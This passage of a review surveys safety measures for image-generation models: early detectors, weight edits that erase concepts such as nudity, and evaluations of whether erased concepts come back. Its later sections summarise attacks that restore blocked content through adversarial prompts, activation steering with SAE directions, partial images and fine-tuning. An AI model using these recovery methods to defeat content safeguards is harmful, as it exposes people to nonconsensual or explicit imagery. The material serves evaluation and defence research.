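The most important comparison for an early detector is with a classifier run on finished images, and the evidence on this is weak. Liu and colleagues say Wukong's accuracy is comparable to that of image filters, but they did not include image filters in their experiments. IGD and CSTI were compared with prompt filters, other early detectors and methods that suppress concepts. FlowGuard's tests included image classifiers, but these were run on its rough reconstructions, not on finished images. Operators should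 therefore keep checking finished images even if they add an early detector.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Most of these tests used similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but a public service may receive far more harmless requests. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests. Out of a million requests, 1,000 would be harmful and 999,000 would be harmless.

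| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests stopped | Share of stopped requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 950 | 1.9% |
| 26% | 259,740 | 950 | 0.4% |

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would stop more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one. An ordinary user would lose about one image in 100. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 40 million of the 4 billion images that people create each week with OpenAI's tools.

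The false alarms would also fall mainly on certain users, such as artists who draw nudes or people who write about medicine. Li and colleagues tested for such false alarms with 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, after adapting the trainable detectors with 200 similar examples. CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% of the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. IGD flagged about 16% on both models, and a simple text classifier flagged 38%. The 300 ordinary harmless prompts used to set CSTI's threshold are too few to measure a 1% rate reliably, since 1% of them is only three prompts.

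When harmful requests are rare, stopping them early also saves little time overall. Stopping SDXL after step 15 cuts a request's generation time from 6.6 to 1.9 seconds, and the savings across all five models ranged from 61% to 72%. But if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect detector would reduce the service's total generation time by only 0.07%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, nearly all the time saved would come from refusing harmless requests. The savings would matter more if someone flooded the service with harmful prompts.

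An early detector may be better used to select requests for closer inspection. In the 1% example, the operator could let the 10,940 flagged requests finish and run a more accurate classifier on the images. If that classifier also caught 95% of harmful images and had a 1% false-alarm rate, it would block about 900 harmful images and 100 harmless ones. This assumes that the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic because both might wrongly flag a picture of swimwear.

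### When users run the model themselves

Like filters and steering, these detectors work only while an operator controls the system. Someone who downloads the weights can switch off even an accurate detector, and the model can still generate everything it could before the detector was added.

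## Editing the weights to remove a concept

A developer can edit a model's weights before releasing it, so that every user runs the edited network and has no filter, detector or steering code to switch off. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) leaves methods with detachable modules out of its comparison because users can trivially undo them. But a weight edit only helps if the original weights stay private, because anyone who already has an unedited model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, can keep using it.

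Retraining on filtered data also changes the weights, but it takes much more computation. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave the model the 4,703 I2P prompts, and 417 of the images still showed exposed body parts, compared with 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

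### ESD: training a model against its own prediction

The same team's alternative, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), needs only the name of the concept. It makes an image x less likely the more strongly the model associates it with the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

The number η sets how strongly the edit suppresses the concept. If two images are equally likely before the edit, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 of showing nudity, then setting η to 1 makes the first image one-eighth as likely as the second.

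A diffusion model doesn't compute these probabilities directly, but the difference between its noise estimates with and without the prompt plays the same role. ESD therefore trains the model to match this target:

target = ε̂_old(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε̂_old(zₜ, c) − ε̂_old(zₜ, ∅)]

loss = ‖ε̂(zₜ, c) − target‖²

Here ε̂_old comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and ε̂ comes from the copy being trained. The target is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. In the earlier guidance example, one number in the estimate was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. With η at 1, the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. After training, guidance pushes the image away from the concept. At a scale of 7.5, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55 instead of 0.95, assuming the estimate without a prompt hasn't changed.

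Training takes 1,000 steps. The model makes its own partly denoised images from the concept's name, so the developer doesn't have to collect any.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which suits an artist's style because the effect depends on the artist's name being in the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers of the U-Net, which suits nudity because many prompts produce it without mentioning it. With η at 1, ESD-u reduced the number of I2P images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Higher settings removed more nudity but did more damage to images of ordinary objects:

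| η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

At the weakest setting, FID on everyday captions improved slightly, from 14.5 to 13.7, so a developer who checked only FID would have missed the damage to objects.

Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 13% on the erased object and from 78% to 63% on the other nine. Erasing French horns worked almost perfectly but reduced accuracy on the other objects from 76% to 49%. Churches were the hardest to erase. The classifier still recognised 54% of them, and ESD sometimes removed only the crosses from the buildings.

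### UCE: sending words to a different meaning

ESD has to train the network for each new concept. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced this training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, changes only the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. For each matrix, it finds the new version W that minimises

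Σ_E ‖W·c − W_old·c*‖² + Σ_P ‖W·p − W_old·p‖²

The sum over E covers the concepts to erase. It makes each concept's text vector c produce the output that its replacement's text vector c* produced before the edit. The replacement for an artist's name could be "art", and the replacement for "nudity" is an empty prompt. The sum over P covers the concepts to preserve, and it penalises any change in the output for their text vectors p.

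Both sums are quadratic in W, so the minimum has an exact formula:

W = (Σ_E W_old·c*·cᵀ + Σ_P W_old·p·pᵀ) · (Σ_E c·cᵀ + Σ_P p·pᵀ)⁻¹

The left bracket pairs each listed text vector with its intended output. The inverse on the right corrects for overlap between the vectors. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* uses these two sums. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes UCE with a third term, which helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse exists.

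In an invented example, text vectors have two entries and W produces a single number. W_old is (4, 2). The developer wants "nude" to produce 1, the output for an empty prompt, and wants the output for "person" to stay the same. The formula gives W = (1, 5).

| Word | Text vector | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nude (erase) | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| person (preserve) | (1, 1) | 6 | 6 |
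| dress (not listed) | (0, 1) | 2 | 5 |

The edit does exactly what the developer asked, but it more than doubles the output for "dress". The vectors for "nude" and "person" overlap, so the edit can keep the output for "person" fixed only by changing how the matrix responds to the other entry. In a real model, a longer list of preserved words reduces this problem, but the developer can't list every word.

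UCE can also erase many concepts at once. Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and listed the rest as concepts to preserve. Erasing 100 artists raised FID only from 14.5 to 15.1 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.1. Erasing 500 raised FID to 72.4 and lowered the CLIP score to 21.1, so the model had become much worse in general.

### Letting interpretability choose the weights

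The two versions of ESD already rely on a simple form of interpretation. The researchers compared attention layers as the model generated similar car images. Cross-attention contributed to the car only if the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed either way. This is why they left the cross-attention weights unchanged when erasing nudity.

DiffQuickFix uses a more precise result. Causal tracing had shown Basu and colleagues that only one layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder could restore a missing style or object, so they edited the output matrix of that layer:

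minimise Σ ‖W·k − v‖² + λ · ‖W − W_old‖²

Here k is the vector that reaches the output matrix at the last token of "Van Gogh", and v is the output that the original matrix gives for a neutral replacement. The number λ limits how far the matrix moves from its original values. This formula also has an exact solution, which takes less than a second to compute. Basu and colleagues report that this method is about 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning, with similar CLIP scores for removal.

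DiffQuickFix removed up to ten styles and objects at once in the main test, and 50 artists' styles in another. It could also update facts, such as who the US president is. Before the edit, images of the president matched Donald Trump better than Joe Biden, with CLIP scores of 0.28 and 0.22. Afterwards, the scores were 0.23 for Trump and 0.29 for Biden.

These experiments are good evidence that interpretation can guide an edit, because the same calculation failed in the text encoder's other self-attention layers. But the λ term restrains all changes equally instead of protecting particular concepts. Gandikota and colleagues warn that an earlier method with the same kind of term could affect neighbouring concepts, so that an edit to make more doctors female might also change teachers. DiffQuickFix left Monet's style intact after removing Van Gogh's, but the only evidence is example images.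 The method also depends on a single controlling layer, which SDXL's text encoders don't have.

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to PixArt-α. They ranked its 28 transformer blocks by how much each carried an artist's style from the prompt into the image, then fine-tuned only the top five. To erase Van Gogh's style, for example, they generated images from prompts about "a painting" and added noise to them. They then trained the model to predict that noise from the same prompts with Van Gogh's style added, so it learned to treat the two kinds of prompt alike.

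They did this for 30 artists and compared the results with fine-tuning all 28 blocks:

| Measure | Five blocks compared with all 28 |
|---|---|
| Removal of the target style | About the same |
| Preservation of related styles | Better |
| General image quality (FID) | Better |
| Training time | 15–20% less |
| Memory | About 30% less |

Choosing blocks therefore improved precision without making removal noticeably stronger. Some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights, since the baseline was a full fine-tune rather than a fine-tune of five randomly chosen blocks. The right number of blocks also varies. In a separate test that swapped the prompt without changing any weights, Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks to suppress and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine this number from their ranking alone.

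Pruning works at the smaller scale of individual neurons. The developer looks for those that respond most to a concept and permanently sets their weights to zero. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) describes one method, ConceptPrune, as removing concepts without retraining. Bae and colleagues used a closely related method when they removed components from the OV circuit, where the components for nudity also seemed to represent the human figure. Pruning a neuron disables it for every prompt, so the method can be precise only if the model has neurons that serve the harmful concept and little else.

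### Collateral damage on UnlearnCanvas

UnlearnCanvas shows how much these edits can damage other concepts. Zhang and colleagues measured these scores after erasing objects, along with the time each method took. Concept Ablation (CA) also trains the model to treat a concept as a more general one.

| Method | Target blocked (UA) | Other objects kept (IRA) | Styles kept (CRA) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
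| UCE | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% | 7 minutes |
| ESD | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% | 103 minutes |
| SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 11 minutes |
| CA | 46.67% | 90.11% | 81.97% | 12 minutes |

UCE blocked the most targets, but after an edit meant to remove one object, the classifier recognised only 39% of the other objects. The damage can also increase suddenly. When Zhang and colleagues erased several styles one after another, UCE's average score for retained concepts fell from 81% to 29% after the second request.

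SalUn blocked somewhat fewer targets than ESD and did almost no damage. This is probably partly because SalUn trains the model to draw a different concept in place of the target, while ESD only pushes the model away from the target, which often leaves a picture with no clear object. SalUn's images shifted towards 11 different objects. They still showed some object outlines, though not the target's, and kept the style better than ESD's images did.

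UCE's poor scores may not apply to other models and concepts. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, erased objects such as birds and cats from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After UCE's edit, CLIP still recognised 98.5% of the other objects. Their test had only ten kinds of object, which are easier to tell apart than the UnlearnCanvas categories, and it used a different model. The two studies may also have listed different words to preserve. A developer should therefore test an edit on the model and concepts that matter, instead of relying on a published score.

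### What interpretation adds

Cywiński and Deja explain that SalUn selects weights with a saliency map, which scores each weight by how strongly a small change to it would affect the training loss. It then trains only the highest-scoring weights. The map identifies which weights to change, but nobody has to understand what those weights represent. SalUn doesn't use concept directions, SAE features or causal tracing.

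Its three scores for objects average 94.3%, compared with 90.0% for the latest version of SAeUron, which relies on interpreted features. So for removing ordinary objects, interpretation hasn't produced better results than a good automatic choice of weights combined with a sensible replacement.

Interpretation can still save computation. DiffQuickFix edits one matrix in under a second, while SalUn needed 31 GB of memory and 11 minutes. Interpretation can also help a developer predict failures. If the self-attention layers can produce nudity without a word for it in the prompt, an edit limited to cross-attention will probably miss some prompts. SAeUron did better than SalUn at removing styles, so interpreted features may make that kind of removal more precise.

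To measure the benefit properly, researchers would need to keep the training target the same and change only how they select the weights, for example by causal tracing, by saliency or at random. DiffQuickFix's test of other layers and Zarei and colleagues' test of all blocks each cover part of this comparison.

### Two methods from 2026

Sun and colleagues argue that UCE damages other concepts because it adds a correction to the weights, which can change both the lengths of the vectors in a matrix and the angles between them. Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), rotates all the vectors together, which preserves both. For example, rotating (3, 4) and (4, −3) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (3, 4). Both vectors still have length 5 and are still at right angles.

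The team first tried three changes to the cross-attention weights while generating a cat. Halving all the weights made almost no difference. Rotating all the vectors in a layer together changed the cat, and rotating each vector separately ruined the image. The team concluded that a concept depends mainly on the directions of the vectors, and general image quality on the angles between them. The main evidence is a small set of cat pictures, but the conclusion agrees with earlier work on other networks.

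For a single concept, OCE looks for a rotation P that minimises

‖P·W·C − W·C*‖² + ‖P·W·C₀ − W·C₀‖², with PᵀP = I

C holds the text vectors to erase, C* their replacements and C₀ the vectors to preserve. The condition PᵀP = I means that P preserves lengths and angles. To find P, OCE puts the desired outputs side by side in a matrix B and the current outputs in a matrix A. It then computes the singular value decomposition B·Aᵀ = U·Σ·Vᵀ, which gives the best rotation, P = U·Vᵀ.

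When an edit removes many concepts, matching each one to its own replacement creates conflicts. In that case, OCE treats the concepts as a group and discourages their outputs from pointing in directions unrelated to the replacements.

Sun and colleagues tested OCE on five kinds of object, erased one at a time, and on 100 celebrities erased together. They also tested MACE, which, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), trains a small LoRA for each concept and merges the LoRAs with an exact formula.

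| Method | Erased objects still recognised | Other objects recognised | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Time for 100 celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | – |
| ESD | 16.2% | 85.6% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 30 minutes |
| UCE | 14.0% | 98.5% | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 8.3% | 96.9% | 8.0% | 91.6% | 30 minutes |
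| OCE | 4.6% | 98.7% | 3.4% | 94.4% | 4.3 seconds |

OCE's advantage over UCE and ESD is large, especially for celebrities. Its lead is smaller over SPEED, the best recent competitor, which also uses an exact formula. SPEED left 5.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable and kept 92.7% of the others. For nudity, OCE reduced the share of I2P images that NudeNet flagged from 52% to 11%, while UCE reduced it to 24%.

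Chatthee and colleagues found that existing methods could preserve everyday images yet still damage the concepts closest to the target. For example, erasing Barack Obama could damage images of Will Smith. *CRCE* (2025) identifies a related weakness in ESD, which trains on the target without accounting for related concepts.

Their method, PPAA, limits how far the edit can move a concept. It fine-tunes the key and value matrices with two main losses:

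push = max(sim(W·c, W_old·c) − m_push, 0)

pull = max(m_pull − sim(W·c, W_old·g) / sim(W_old·c, W_old·g), 0)

Here c is the target, g is a general concept such as "person", and sim is the cosine similarity. The push loss moves Obama's output away from its original direction, and falls to zero once their similarity is below m_push. The pull loss keeps the output close enough to "person". If m_pull is 0.4 and the original similarity between Obama and "person" is 0.6, the edited similarity should stay above 0.24. Other losses preserve the general concept and the model's ability to denoise without a prompt.

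The team also ran a small test on FLUX, erasing Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse. They measured damage with CMMD, a distance between images from the edited and original models, where lower is better.

| Method | Target still recognised | Damage to other concepts (CMMD) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33% | 268 |
| ESD | 0% | 1,512 |
| PPAA | 1% | 240 |

ESD removed the targets but noticeably changed Donald Duck, while UCE failed to remove Mickey Mouse. Sun and colleagues also applied OCE to FLUX. Because FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, they edited layers that process the text embeddings. In their example images, OCE removed a character, a style, a celebrity and nudity. Weight edits can therefore work in diffusion transformers, but three concepts and a set of example images are much weaker evidence than the results for Stable Diffusion.

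### Erasing a combination and keeping its parts

Some images are harmful only because of the concepts they combine, such as a nude picture of a named politician. Xie and colleagues list erasing such combinations among the practical problems that researchers have studied too little. The UnlearnCanvas test of style and object pairs, such as dogs in a cartoon style, shows how difficult it is to erase combinations by editing weights. FMN and EDiff are two more fine-tuning methods.

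| Method | Combination blocked | Other objects in that style kept | That object in other styles kept | Unrelated images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| UCE | 76.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 35.4% |
| EDiff | 71.3% | 35.2% | 26.3% | 51.5% |
| FMN | 45.4% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |

None of the nine methods in the benchmark blocked more than half of the combinations while keeping more than half of both kinds of related image. SalUn, which was very precise with single objects, blocked fewer than half of the combinations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ESD fails because it trains on a single prompt, which doesn't define where the erasure should stop.

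UCE may have a more basic problem. Suppose the text vector for a nude politician were simply the sum of a vector a for the politician and a vector b for nudity. For any matrix W,

W·(a + b) = W·a + W·b

A linear edit that keeps the outputs for a and b must also keep the output for their sum, so it can't block the combination. OCE's rotation is also linear and would have the same limit. Real text encoders don't simply add words together, because the vector for each token depends on the words before it. This gives an edit something specific to the combination to target, but perhaps not much. Sun and colleagues say that erasing relational and compositional concepts needs further work.

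The best result for combinations comes from SAEParate, the SAE method that treats each pair as a concept of its own. But it acts during generation, so a user with the weights could remove it. ESD makes a form of steering permanent by training the model to reproduce the steered noise estimates. A developer could similarly train the model to reproduce the noise estimates it produces with SAEParate applied. The retrained model would need its own tests for collateral damage, because training could blur the distinctions that SAEParate's features make.

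## Testing whether a removed concept stays removed

A model that no longer draws a concept on request may have lost the ability to draw it, or it may just have stopped responding to the usual words. The images can look the same in both cases, but the difference matters when someone tries other wording, changes the model's activations or trains it further.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two outcomes of erasing a concept, avoidance and removal. With avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides the image but may leave the model able to generate the concept. With removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely under any prompt, so the model generates something similar instead. A model that only avoids churches wouldn't generate one for the prompt "a church", but it might still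 complete a partial image of one.

The team erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used UCE, both versions of ESD and four other methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to make images of the concept less likely.
- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and fine-tunes the model against them.
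- RECE edits the cross-attention weights with an exact formula, and repeats the edit for text vectors that still produce the concept.

They then tested whether the concept came back when they optimised the model's input, gave it an unfinished picture from the original model, or added extra noise during generation. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. For the original model, it did so in about 78% of images. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

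| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 45% | 13% | 72% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Task Vector | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

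UCE and both versions of ESD lean towards avoidance. They blocked the erased concept nearly every time under ordinary prompts, but it often returned in the other tests. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal, but it also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. General damage can't fully explain its result, because the classifier still recognised half of the unrelated concepts and almost none of the erased ones.

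The other three methods gave mixed results. With RECE, adversarial prompts brought the concept back in only 7% of images, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the edit was durable. STEREO resisted both kinds of input search but was weaker when given an unfinished picture. Task Vector did well on most measures but could still fill in a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when part of the painting was missing.

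For the extra-noise test, Lu and colleagues generated several images and kept the one closest to the concept, so a single attempt would succeed less often. They also had each model fill in a missing part of a picture, and the classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the results for every method. But the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part the researchers had left in place, so these figures are weak evidence of what the model itself could draw.

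The team also examined the images each model generated as the edit grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to converge on one replacement for the concept, while ESD produced more varied images, much like those from an empty prompt. This fits the distinction, but it is weaker evidence than the concept reappearing, because a model that avoids the concept could also converge on one replacement.

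The most resistant methods damaged unrelated concepts more, so more durable removal seems to be somewhat less precise. None of the 13 concepts was nudity or violence.

### Looking inside the edited model

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's activations could bring back an erased concept. Its method, SAE-Audit, needs both the original and the edited model. It uses SAEs trained only on the original to find features that respond less strongly to the concept after the edit. As the edited model generates an image, SAE-Audit adds a fixed direction to its activations, based on the original model's values for those features. The weights, prompt and starting noise stay the same.

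The team applied this to six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure, a more recent method that changes only cross-attention weights. The concepts were four objects, four artists' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

This gave 78 combinations of method and concept, of which 67 were testable. The other 11 had too few cases where the original model drew the concept and the edited model didn't. In about a fifth of all candidate cases, the edit simply failed, and the concept still appeared without any intervention.

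As a control, the team added random directions of matched strength. They counted a concept as returned if the SAE direction did significantly better than the random directions and raised the detector's success rate by at least 20 percentage points. By this standard, the concept returned in 40 of the 67 combinations.

The table compares three kinds of direction. A dense direction is a difference of means over the whole activation, computed without an SAE. The percentages show how often a detector found the concept.

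| Concepts | Combinations in which the concept returned | SAE direction | Dense direction | Random direction | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 68% | 20% | 4% | 100% |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66% | 18% | 5% | 91% |
| Styles | 5 of 19 | 24% | 37% | 1% | 71% |
| Copyrighted content | 9 of 20 | 17% | 4% | 1% | 94% |
| All | 40 of 67 | 40% | 20% | 2% | 89% |

Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles and copyrighted content in 14 of 39. Random directions of the same size had very little effect, so the result depends on the direction and not only on the size of the disturbance. Directions for the wrong concept succeeded only 4% of the time.

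A concept that doesn't return in this test may only need a different direction, so the results don't show that the edits removed most styles. Dense directions brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the SAE directions mostly failed to do. The SAE directions brought back a style in five cases, all of them Seurat, whose dots may be easy for the detector to confuse with pointillism in general.

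The removed concept returned in 9 of 13 combinations for UCE and 8 of 13 for ESD-x, but only 5 of 13 for ESD-u, the only one of the six methods that doesn't edit cross-attention. Lu and colleagues also found ESD-u harder to reverse than UCE or ESD-x when they used optimised inputs. A plausible explanation is that editing cross-attention stops the prompt from triggering the concept but doesn't change the layers that draw it. ESD-u isn't safe either, because nudity was one of the five concepts that returned.

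### How much the audit proves

The count of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues ran each test with two rules for choosing layers and counted it as a success if either rule worked. One rule alone gave 22 successes and the other gave 37. They describe these results as exploratory because they had looked at some test results before settling on the method, and they reused some of the test scenes.

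A new test, with the direction fixed in advance, gave a much smaller effect. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%) with the SAE direction and in none of 48 with the random one. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is below the team's 20-point threshold, and the 15% is well below the 76% for the same combination in the exploratory results. The exploratory percentages are therefore probably too high.

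The detector can also count fragments as the whole concept. Some images contained cat fur but no cat, and in several bicycle images, repeated frames replaced the person in the prompt. But at least some of the recoveries were real. Of the 40 combinations in which the concept returned, 31 passed an automatic check that the image still showed the requested scene. In a separate sample judged by three people, 10 of 20 images with the direction showed both a cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 random controls.

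A harder problem is that the direction carries information from the original model, so it could make the edited model draw the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited model may have kept a weakened version of the concept, or only the general ability to draw whatever the direction describes, and SAE-Audit can't distinguish between the two. It does show that the later layers can still turn the right signal into the concept, which is enough to rule out a strong claim of removal.

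The audit needs the original model, which can still draw the concept, so its result is weak evidence about practical risk. It is most useful to a developer who wants to compare edits before releasing one.

The evidence for diffusion transformers is very weak. In a small test on FLUX.1 schnell, the team tried to bring back the English Springer Spaniel after another method had erased it. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 images with the SAE direction and 8 with the random one, a difference that could easily be chance.

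A successful recovery also doesn't show that the SAE has found the features the model uses. In one test, recovery didn't change with a much worse SAE, which explained 47% of the variance instead of 78%. In another, features chosen with SAeUron's score brought back cats in 21 of 48 images, while features chosen because the edit had weakened them brought back cats in only 8.

### Did SAeUron's robustness hold up?

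Cywiński and Deja reported that SAeUron was highly robust to adversarial prompts, with almost no loss of unlearning accuracy (UA). A later test seems to contradict this. *SAEmnesia* reports that SAeUron's UA on UnlearnCanvas objects fell from 83.7% to 34.2% under the same attack with the same settings. Cassano and colleagues give identical figures, but these come from the same team as *SAEmnesia*, so they aren't independent confirmation.

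The two results appear to measure different things. The main SAeUron test seems to have covered styles, because Cywiński and Deja report a separate test for objects, in which SAeUron's UA also fell sharply. The later figures therefore agree with the original object results and don't refute the style result.

The fall in UA is harder to interpret. Cywiński and Deja argue that the object usually stays absent. SAeUron often leaves no clear object in the picture, but the classifier still has to pick a label, and the attack counts as successful as soon as it picks the target. If the classifier picked at random among the 20 objects at each of 40 attempts, it would pick the target at least once in 87% of cases (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), even if no image contained it. Real labels aren't independent or evenly spread, but repeated attempts can still inflate the success rate.

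Two other results support this explanation. The average CLIP score between the images and the target's name rose only from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after it. Under a different attack, which works without access to the protected model, SAeUron's UA fell only from 82.0% to 79.5%. However, that attack may be weaker, and the average CLIP score could stay nearly the same even if the object returned in some images. People would have to look at a random sample of the attacked images to settle the question.

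The table gives object UA under the stronger attack, with and without patch replacement.

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| SAeUron with replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| SAEmnesia with replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% |

SAEmnesia did better than SAeUron, but its UA still fell by 40 points. These figures provide no evidence that replacement makes the block harder to bypass.

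For nudity, SAeUron's results were much stronger. Cywiński and Deja used 143 prompts that produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With SAeUron, none of them produced nudity before the attack, and two (1.4%) did after it. The rate rose from 20% to 76% with ESD, from 22% to 80% with UCE, and from 1% to 11% with SalUn. These rates measure detectable nudity, not image quality, so some of SAeUron's blocked images may have been visibly damaged, as nearly all of SAEmnesia's were.

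### Training against adversarial prompts

Some developers make an edit more durable by including adversarial prompts in its training. *AEGIS* argues that this isn't enough if the edit targets only one word. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's noise estimate changed a lot for "naked" but little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The concept could still be recovered through these related meanings.

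AEGIS therefore replaces the fixed target of ESD's edit, the text vector for "nudity", with a learned vector that training moves towards the centre of the whole group of related meanings. It otherwise keeps ESD's formula.

A second part of AEGIS protects other concepts. Many methods do this with ordinary images and captions, but AEGIS penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones. This penalty can work against the erasure, so AEGIS removes the part of the penalty's update that points opposite to the erasure update. For example, if erasure pushes two weights along (1, 0) and the penalty pushes them along (−2, 3), AEGIS changes the penalty's push to (0, 3).

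The table shows the effect of adding the learned target to two existing methods. Each percentage is the share of nudity prompts that still produced nudity. AdvUnlearn, an earlier method, already trains against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4% | 76.1% |
| ESD with the learned target | 6.4% | 26.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.5% | 64.8% |
| AdvUnlearn with the learned target | 1.4% | 5.6% |

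This is a good comparison because only the target changes within each pair, and the improvement is large both times. The size of the second improvement is less certain because Cywiński and Deja list 21.1% for AdvUnlearn after the same attack, compared with 64.8% here. The two papers may have tested different versions, so their tables shouldn't be combined to judge AEGIS's lead over other defences.

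*AEGIS* reports that the full method has little effect on unrelated concepts, which would make it an exception to the trade-off Lu and colleagues found. But the figures above cover only attacks made through the prompt. STEREO also trains against adversarial prompts, and its erased concepts still returned in 21% of images when the model started from an unfinished picture. An independent group should run the same range of tests on AEGIS before anyone says that its edits remove concepts.

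### Further training

Further training is the most important test for a model with public weights. None of the results above measure its effect, because the researchers changed only the input, the sampling or the activations, not the edited weights.

The evidence here is thin. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ping Liu and Chi Zhang as showing that light fine-tuning can bring back erased behaviour. This would be expected if an edit only makes the model avoid a concept, since fine-tuning would mainly have to reconnect the prompt with abilities the model still has. The result doesn't show how the methods in this section compare, or whether more thorough removal makes recovery much slower.

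It would be more useful to measure how much fine-tuning is needed to restore a removed concept than to test only whether it can be restored. With enough examples, fine-tuning can teach a model a concept that it was never trained on, so even perfect removal wouldn't prevent a concept from returning. Researchers could compare the training needed to restore the concept in the edited model with the training needed to teach it to a similar model that had never been trained on it. If the two amounts were about equal, the edit would have been as effective as could be expected, but if restoring the concept took only 1% as much training, the edit would have left nearly all of it in the model.

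Researchers should also test whether fine-tuning for unrelated purposes weakens the edit. A user who trains the model on landscapes or product photographs might do this by accident, and a developer would want to know that before release.

### A checklist for claims of erasure

Someone who reads that a method has erased a concept can ask the following questions:

1. Which concepts and which model did the researchers test? Results for painting styles don't carry over to objects or nudity, and results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't carry over to FLUX.
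2. How often did the original model draw the concept under the same prompts and with the same detector? A low rate after the edit means little if the rate was already low.
3. What do the images show instead? Someone should look at a random sample, since a classifier can count a grey smear as a success.
4. Did the tests go beyond the concept's name? They should include related words, innocent prompts that tend to produce the concept, adversarial prompts and, if the model accepts pictures, visual context.
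5. Did anyone test the model's internals as well as its prompts? Such a test needs a random control of the same strength and more than one kind of direction.
6. Did the researchers fix the method before they saw the test results, and how many images did they use? If a concept appears in none of 48 independent images, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.
7. Did an independent group run the attacks, and did it adapt them to this particular edit?
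8. How much training does it take to bring the concept back, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it?
9. What happened to similar harmless concepts at the same settings? A durability score from a strong edit and a precision score from a weak one don't describe the same model.
10. Who will control the model? If users can download the weights, the answer to question 8 matters most.

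## How the results compare with language models

Researchers developed many of these methods on language models, which produce text one token at a time. Comparing diffusion models with language models helps distinguish the weaknesses of the methods from the difficulties of generating images.

### The refusal direction

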